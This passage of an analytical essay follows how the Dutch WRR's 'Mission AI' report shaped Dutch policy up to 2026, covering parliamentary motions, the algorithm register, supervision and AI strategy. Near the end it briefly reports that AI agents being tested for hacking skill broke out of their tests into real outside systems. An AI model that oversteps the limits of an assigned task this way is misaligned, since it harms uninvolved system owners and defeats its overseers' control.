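Van Weerdenburg objected that this was an existing budget for people who struggle with computers, relabelled as AI spending. Adriaansens replied that people have to know how a computer works before they can use AI. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, said that four to five million people in the Netherlands could not take part fully in digital life, and acknowledged that explaining AI would take much more than teaching them basic skills. Neither showed that the money was new. Van Weerdenburg also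 suspected that the promised yearly survey of digital skills was an old one by the national statistics office, but Van Huffelen said it was a separate, more detailed survey by the University of Amsterdam, already running and due in its final form in 2024.

Most of the argument, however, was about the coordination centre. Van Weerdenburg wanted an independent place that anyone in society could turn to, instead of a "patchwork" of official working groups. Her best argument was that if ministries coordinated themselves, parliament had to rely on ministers' own letters to find out how well they were doing it, and the letter in front of her gave her no confidence. In slides for the same committee, *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, the WRR had suggested that the centre could help MPs prepare their debates and that its yearly survey could also inform the public, neither of which a closed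 committee of directors-general does.

Adriaansens answered that the WRR's goal mattered more than the means. The cabinet had strengthened coordination among the ministries through the official committee, among supervisors through a new directorate at the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, and between government and society through NL AIC, which by then had about 500 members. She also objected in principle to placing coordination in an outside body, because this would move responsibility away from the ministries, and the cabinet had chosen to bear it itself. She asked MPs to judge the cabinet by its yearly progress reports, and cited 230 million euros of investment in AI knowledge, innovation and talent as proof that it was acting.

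In its slides, the council had advised readers to think first about which functions the government needed. This helps the minister's case, because several bodies can share those functions. Between them, her three bodies could bring officials together, pool expertise and pass on warnings. But NL AIC was founded to accelerate AI and had companies among its members, so it is an odd substitute for a government's own source of advice. The AP's directorate had barely begun, as Adriaansens admitted. None of the three gave AI a fixed place among ministers, which the WRR had considered essential.

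The centre the WRR proposed might not have been the independent watchdog Van Weerdenburg had in mind, because it would itself have come under a ministry.

Dekker-Abdulaziz took a position between the two. She praised the cabinet's work but asked for a centre of expertise that would combine economic, social, legal, technical and ethical knowledge, and for an up-to-date strategy covering the whole government. Adriaansens referred her to NL AIC and its regional hubs. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that these still lacked the link with government, and asked whether the hubs might eventually become an integrated centre. Van Weerdenburg asked whether D66 would support a motion to force a decision, and Dekker-Abdulaziz said she would first wait for the cabinet's answer.

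Rajkowski was milder. She agreed with the cabinet's general approach, though she thought the cabinet might need to move faster, and believed that the coordination the WRR wanted was already happening in another form. The minister's list of activities answered her question about AI diplomacy to her satisfaction. She also asked about the WRR's AI licence, citing two mathematicians in Delft who wanted to go further by creating a profession of "AI engineer", whose members would be tested on values and human rights as well as on code. Adriaansens said that NL AIC was developing a certificate for professionals and promised to ask the technical universities for their ideas.

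The minister conceded that the WRR's research and the government's own policy had developed side by side for years, and that they might not have been connected well enough. Van Weerdenburg wondered why a government would ask for advice, wait three and a half years for it and then explain that it had already moved on.

### Motion 996

Van Weerdenburg and Wybren van Haga, the leader of a small right-wing group, brought the matter to the full chamber on 28 March 2023. In their motion, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023), they asked the government to adopt and carry out the recommendation for a coordination centre and to report on progress soon. They described the centre's tasks in the WRR's terms but did not mention the committee of ministers.

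Adriaansens advised the chamber to reject the motion, repeating her three forms of coordination. She said it was not the right time to add a centre, although she would monitor whether the structure worked. In the exchange recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Van Weerdenburg replied that she did not need an additional organisation. Existing bodies could form the centre, as long as somebody outside the ministry could press the minister to act. Their main remaining disagreement was over who should set the pace.

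The chamber rejected the motion on 4 April. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) names only the supporters, but two other votes on the same page make it possible to work out the rest:

- For: SP, GroenLinks, BIJ1, Volt, DENK, Fractie Den Haan, PvdA, PvdD, SGP, BBB, JA21, PVV, Groep Van Haga and the independent members Gündoğan and Omtzigt.
- Against: VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie and FVD.

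The motion had support from the far left to the far right, but the four coalition parties and FVD defeated it. D66 voted against a centre two months after its spokeswoman, Dekker-Abdulaziz, had asked for something very similar. She gave no reason during the short debate in March. The party may have voted out of loyalty to the coalition, or because she had obtained part of what she wanted by another route.

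In March, Dekker-Abdulaziz called the 2019 action plan badly out of date and tabled a motion asking for an integrated government vision on new AI products such as generative AI. Adriaansens welcomed the motion, and Rajkowski co-signed it. Dekker-Abdulaziz also co-signed Rajkowski's motion, which asked the cabinet to list the harms AI could do to Dutch society and to discuss with organisations how they would reduce the risks before the AI Act took effect. Both motions passed on 4 April, with only Groep Van Haga voting against.

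## 2023 to 2026: the report's ideas in later Dutch policy

Springer published the English edition of *Mission AI* in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It appeared in a series on policy research and was free as an e-book. In its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is the new system technology*, the WRR wrote that its recommendations were also of value to governments in other countries. But the report's example of a program that writes was GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT from 2020. Foreign readers received advice for the coming decades at a time when their governments, like the Dutch one, wanted to know what to do about ChatGPT.

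### The 2024 vision on generative AI

The motion for an integrated vision, which the lower house adopted on the day it rejected the coordination centre, was mainly about generative AI. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) wrote in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* that its development had accelerated and that products already on the market could be very useful to government but also carried risks. An earlier motion had asked for a strategy for education only, and she thought AI affected far more than that. She did not mention the WRR. The motion was first numbered 998 and, once amended, 1003.

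In January 2024 the government published a vision on generative AI for the whole public sector. This was very probably a response to the motion, since it matches the motion in subject and scope and came nine months after the vote, although ChatGPT alone gave ministers reason enough to write one. The WRR contributed indirectly. Its report had led to the cabinet's reply, and Dekker-Abdulaziz first asked for an up-to-date strategy in the debate on that reply.

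The vision came with a promise to monitor generative AI in government. TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, carried out the study, and State Secretary Van Marum of the interior ministry enclosed it with the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a progress letter of 18 December 2025. TNO recommended supporting Dutch and European language models, expanding promising applications and clarifying the rules for buying AI. The WRR had wanted a yearly survey of AI in the whole country, which would have been broader and more frequent.

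The rules for civil servants' use of generative AI changed faster. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *AI-Radar 2026* (2026), a study of AI at the ministries of justice and of asylum, describes how the government took a provisional position in December 2023, after advice from its lawyers and the AP. Several public bodies found that position unclear and too strict. Since April 2025, officials may use generative AI if the government has a contract with the supplier that limits the risks to privacy and security, but they may not use freely available tools in their daily work. The WRR had recommended both this kind of gradual learning and using contracts to keep control over suppliers, though officials could have arrived at either independently.

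### "System technology" as an everyday term

By 2026 Dutch officials routinely used the WRR's term "system technology". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), published in February, describes a broad social transition driven by "AI as a system technology", which requires better control every year. The justice ministry used the term as a chapter title and concluded that AI was a system technology that would change society over the coming decades, but was also, for the moment, a hype. The government's international AI strategy of mid-2026, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, calls AI a system technology in its first sentence.

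The AP and the justice ministry did not credit the WRR in these passages. In the international strategy, the cabinet did not mention the WRR at all, though it cited another council, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV). Successful terms are often used without credit, which makes the WRR's influence hard to measure. An official who writes "system technology" may have read the report or picked up the term from a colleague.

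The term's meaning has also shifted. The WRR used it to argue that a society needs decades to adjust, and warned against seeing technology as a race between nations. In the strategy, the term is followed by a sentence about how countries and companies that master AI gain competitive strength, influence and military capacity.

The justice ministry stayed closer to the original idea, and its findings support the WRR's expectation that organisations would adapt slowly. Of 21 organisations in its survey, two thirds were experimenting with AI, but two thirds had only one or two applications in operation. The ministry blamed inadequate infrastructure, mediocre data, a lack of skills and unclear responsibilities. Its employees took up AI faster than their organisations did. In a staff poll, nearly 80% said they sometimes used AI, at work or privately, and almost a third used it every day. Half considered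 their skills adequate or better, but only 29% had followed any training. The WRR had proposed its AI licence to address this sort of gap. The AI Act requires organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but the ministry noted that nobody had yet defined exactly what that meant.

### The algorithm register

The register opened in December 2022. Three years later, 300 public bodies had published 1,214 algorithms in it, according to the same Tweede Kamer letter. They had classified 31 as high-risk AI systems and 572 as "impactful", while the other 611 fell into a residual category. Another 200 bodies had an account but had published nothing.

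The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was not satisfied with this. Ministries counted 370 algorithms when preparing for the AI Act, but central government had only 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 at the end of the year. The gap may be larger than these totals suggest, because the register also accepts simple algorithms that do not count as AI, so the two lists need not overlap. Many municipal bodies had registered nothing. Of the entries that public bodies added or changed between June and December 2025, almost 20% were for secure email or removing names from documents, and only 15% were for core municipal tasks in welfare and care.

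The register does include some important systems. The police have entered the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which once directed officers to parks to look for car thieves, and the child protection board has entered a program that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. Citizens can now look up what such a system is for, how its owner checks for discrimination and what role humans play in the decision. In 2021 this was possible only in a few places, such as Amsterdam.

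Registration was still not compulsory in February 2026, although the cabinet had promised in 2022 to require it by law. Central government bodies had only agreed among themselves to enter all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. Van Marum commissioned the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries, with results due in the second quarter of 2026. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament on 16 June that the audit was still under way, and she announced no legal duty.

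The audit partly provides the periodic evaluation that the WRR wanted, but it covers what officials write in the register, while the WRR cared at least as much about whether the register started a conversation with the people concerned. On that point, the justice ministry cited a finding by the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society, that the Dutch government involves residents little in developing digital services compared with other countries. The cabinet nevertheless presents the register abroad as an example of good practice.

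### Supervision

The AP's directorate for algorithms now publishes regular reports on the whole country. In February 2026 it rated nine aspects of how well the Netherlands controlled AI and judged progress insufficient on four: the powers of supervisors, technical standards, registration, and learning from incidents. Six months earlier it had rated supervisors' powers as only needing attention.

Its main complaint was about the AI Act, which the EU had adopted in 2024. The Netherlands was far behind schedule in appointing supervisors because parliament had not yet passed the law needed to implement the act. Nobody had arranged money for the AP to prepare for its new tasks in 2026 or to carry them out afterwards, and the AP did not expect a decision before the second quarter. One of about ten technical standards was ready for public consultation that autumn. On 19 November 2025, the European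 Commission had proposed postponing parts of the act by 12 to 18 months.

The AP has an interest in a larger budget, so its account of what it needs calls for some caution. But the law was in fact missing. In December 2025 the cabinet had written, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), that a "regulatory sandbox" would give companies an easy way to ask how the act applied to their products. Two months later the AP pointed out that the sandbox could not open without the law. In 2022 the cabinet had also relied on the draft act to answer the WRR's proposals on feedback, human oversight and training, so any delay to the act delays those answers too.

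The AP could already act under privacy law, and since 2024 it has kept the tax administration, the organisation at the centre of the benefits scandal, under intensified supervision. The tax administration uses more than a hundred models to select cases, such as tax returns that need a closer look. In 2025 the AP found that many of the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no recorded reasons. The tax administration had carried out a privacy assessment for only a small share of the models, and for some it did not know whether a person was involved in the decision. The AP told it to draw up a plan to bring all its models into line with the law.

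### Coordination

Half a year after the Tweede Kamer voted against the coordination centre, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the cabinet to examine whether a Dutch advisory body on AI would add value. No party voted against their motion, according to the chamber's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023). Six days later, Van Weerdenburg won a majority for a motion declaring that AI belonged in the portfolio of the minister responsible for digitalisation. The chamber's *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid* (2023) records that only the CDA opposed it. The VVD and D66, which had helped to defeat the centre, supported her this time. Her motion was easier to support because it expressed an opinion and created no new body.

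The largest change came with the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of 4 July 2025. Central government, provinces, municipalities, water boards and public service providers agreed on it, and the use of AI is one of its six priorities. A council of senior administrators advises on carrying it out. The strategy covers local government, where officials make many of the decisions that affect citizens most. It deals with the government's own digital work, whereas the WRR had also wanted its centre to deal with AI in society at large. The AP feared that the responsible use of AI and citizens' digital rights would receive too little attention among the strategy's other ambitions.

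Power has also shifted inside the ministries. Since 1 January 2026, revised rules have expressly allowed the government's chief information officer to set binding standards for all ministries' information systems, and to make the decision when the ministries' own information officers cannot agree. This is more authority than the WRR had requested for the centre it had proposed, but it covers only government IT, not schools, hospitals or the market.

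The justice ministry's experience suggests that such authority was needed. Its organisations worked separately on similar chatbots before they got a shared assistant, Robin. A government-wide AI competence centre was in development in December 2025 and remained so when the cabinet wrote its international strategy in 2026. In that strategy, the cabinet called central coordination a condition for success but said each ministry would keep its own responsibilities. It did not say who would coordinate or mention a committee of ministers. The cabinet had settled on much the same compromise in 2022.

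### AI diplomacy and access to models

In its December 2025 reply to the AIV, the cabinet compared AI with cybersecurity. The ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer letter that the Netherlands had spent ten years as a pioneer of cyber diplomacy and now had a chance to influence the development of "AI diplomacy". The WRR had recommended AI diplomacy under that name four years earlier, but the ministers traced their plan for an international strategy to a May 2024 motion by the MP Six Dijkstra.

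The strategy contains much of what the WRR had in mind. The cabinet wants to concentrate on a few coalitions of like-minded countries and judge critically whether each international forum adds anything. It also wants to take a more active part in setting technical standards and to train diplomats in AI. It plans to use the Dutch chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 and the EU presidency in 2029 to promote European rules. It has promised parliament a written progress report every two years.

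The cabinet has also moved towards the "AI identity" that it refused to choose in 2022. It has chosen six uses of AI for its own offices, such as handling appeals and captioning debates. In its international strategy, it gives priority to high-tech farming and food, logistics, chips and machinery, health, and defence. These sectors resemble the WRR's candidates, but the cabinet mostly offers them help with exports, investment and research, whereas the WRR had also wanted to adapt roads, farms and hospitals so that AI could work there.

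The cabinet also aims to secure access to the most advanced AI models, nearly all of which come from outside Europe. It considers complete independence neither feasible nor desirable. It wants to reduce the riskiest dependencies, encourage open European language models and work with other EU countries to obtain what Europe cannot make. Its best bargaining position is in chips, because the world depends on Dutch machines to make them. The cabinet also intends to talk to AI companies directly, at the political level if necessary.

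MPs asked in June 2026 whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate them. Aerdts said it did not and cited the AI Act as proof, since it applies to every system on the European market wherever its maker is based. The act shows that the EU could pass such a law in 2024, but it is less clear whether the EU can enforce it against companies whose products its governments need. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid reported that large technology companies were pressing Europe to reduce its rules on AI, including by asking for a pause in the act. The AP attributed the proposed postponement partly to slow preparation by the member states, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation.

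Government purchasing gives some idea of the dependence. Under one central contract, ministries and agencies spent 126 million euros in 2020 and 230 million in 2024 on software and services from eight large suppliers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Part of the increase may be due to different bodies taking part each year. The totals also include KPN, a Dutch company.

### Two judgements of 2021

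The WRR opened its report by quoting a September 2020 article in *The Guardian* that was supposedly written by a robot, though humans turned out to have written much of it. The council remarked that people had written its own report in full and that it expected the same of future advisory reports and most journalism. The English edition repeated this remark in the same month that Rajkowski published her newspaper article written by ChatGPT.

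The expectation has held in the sense that ministries and councils still sign their own reports and answer for them, but it has held up poorly as a prediction about who writes the text. The justice ministry says its staff want AI for tasks such as summarising texts, analysing documents and drafting papers, and its assistant Robin can already rewrite texts in plain language. Van Marum described experiments in which AI proposes clearer wording for laws. Readers in 2026 can no longer assume that a report was written entirely by people unless its authors say so.

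The WRR's other, more important judgement was that the fear of malevolent AI taking over the world was unrealistic. In the same passage, it criticised overconfident predictions about self-driving cars. An animation that accompanied the English edition was also meant to dispel "unrealistic doomsday scenarios".

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real outside systems while the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. The incidents do not refute the WRR, because the agents' assignment was to hack and breaking into a company's network is much less than taking over the world.

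However, because the judgement is about "malevolent" AI, almost no evidence could count against it. The incidents are closer to a danger that Sheikh and colleagues took seriously, a capable system with a badly chosen goal. An agent told to break into a system may go beyond the limits of the test without any malice. The incidents do not show that AI resists correction, which *Mission AI* had set aside as a distant problem. But agents did get out of their tests and into other people's systems, much earlier than a reader of the report would have expected.

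In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned that AI agents working together could produce results nobody intended, and advised organisations to control the group as well as each agent. The justice ministry's study left out human-level AI, which the ministry considered a matter for the future.

In June MPs asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts replied that the cabinet did not plan for one particular scenario and would follow events closely. She wrote that the AI Act contains no limit beyond which development is forbidden, though it sets extra requirements for the most powerful models. The WRR had also advised lawmakers to act more firmly as they learn more. This approach works if a government notices the danger while it can still act, which requires people who test the models.

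The Netherlands does not yet have an institute for that purpose. In its international strategy, the cabinet promised to explore whether one would be desirable and feasible. The Delta Institute, which drew up a national AI plan in November 2025, is working on a proposal for an institute that would inform politicians about AI's safety and its effects on society. The government has reserved no money to carry out the national plan.
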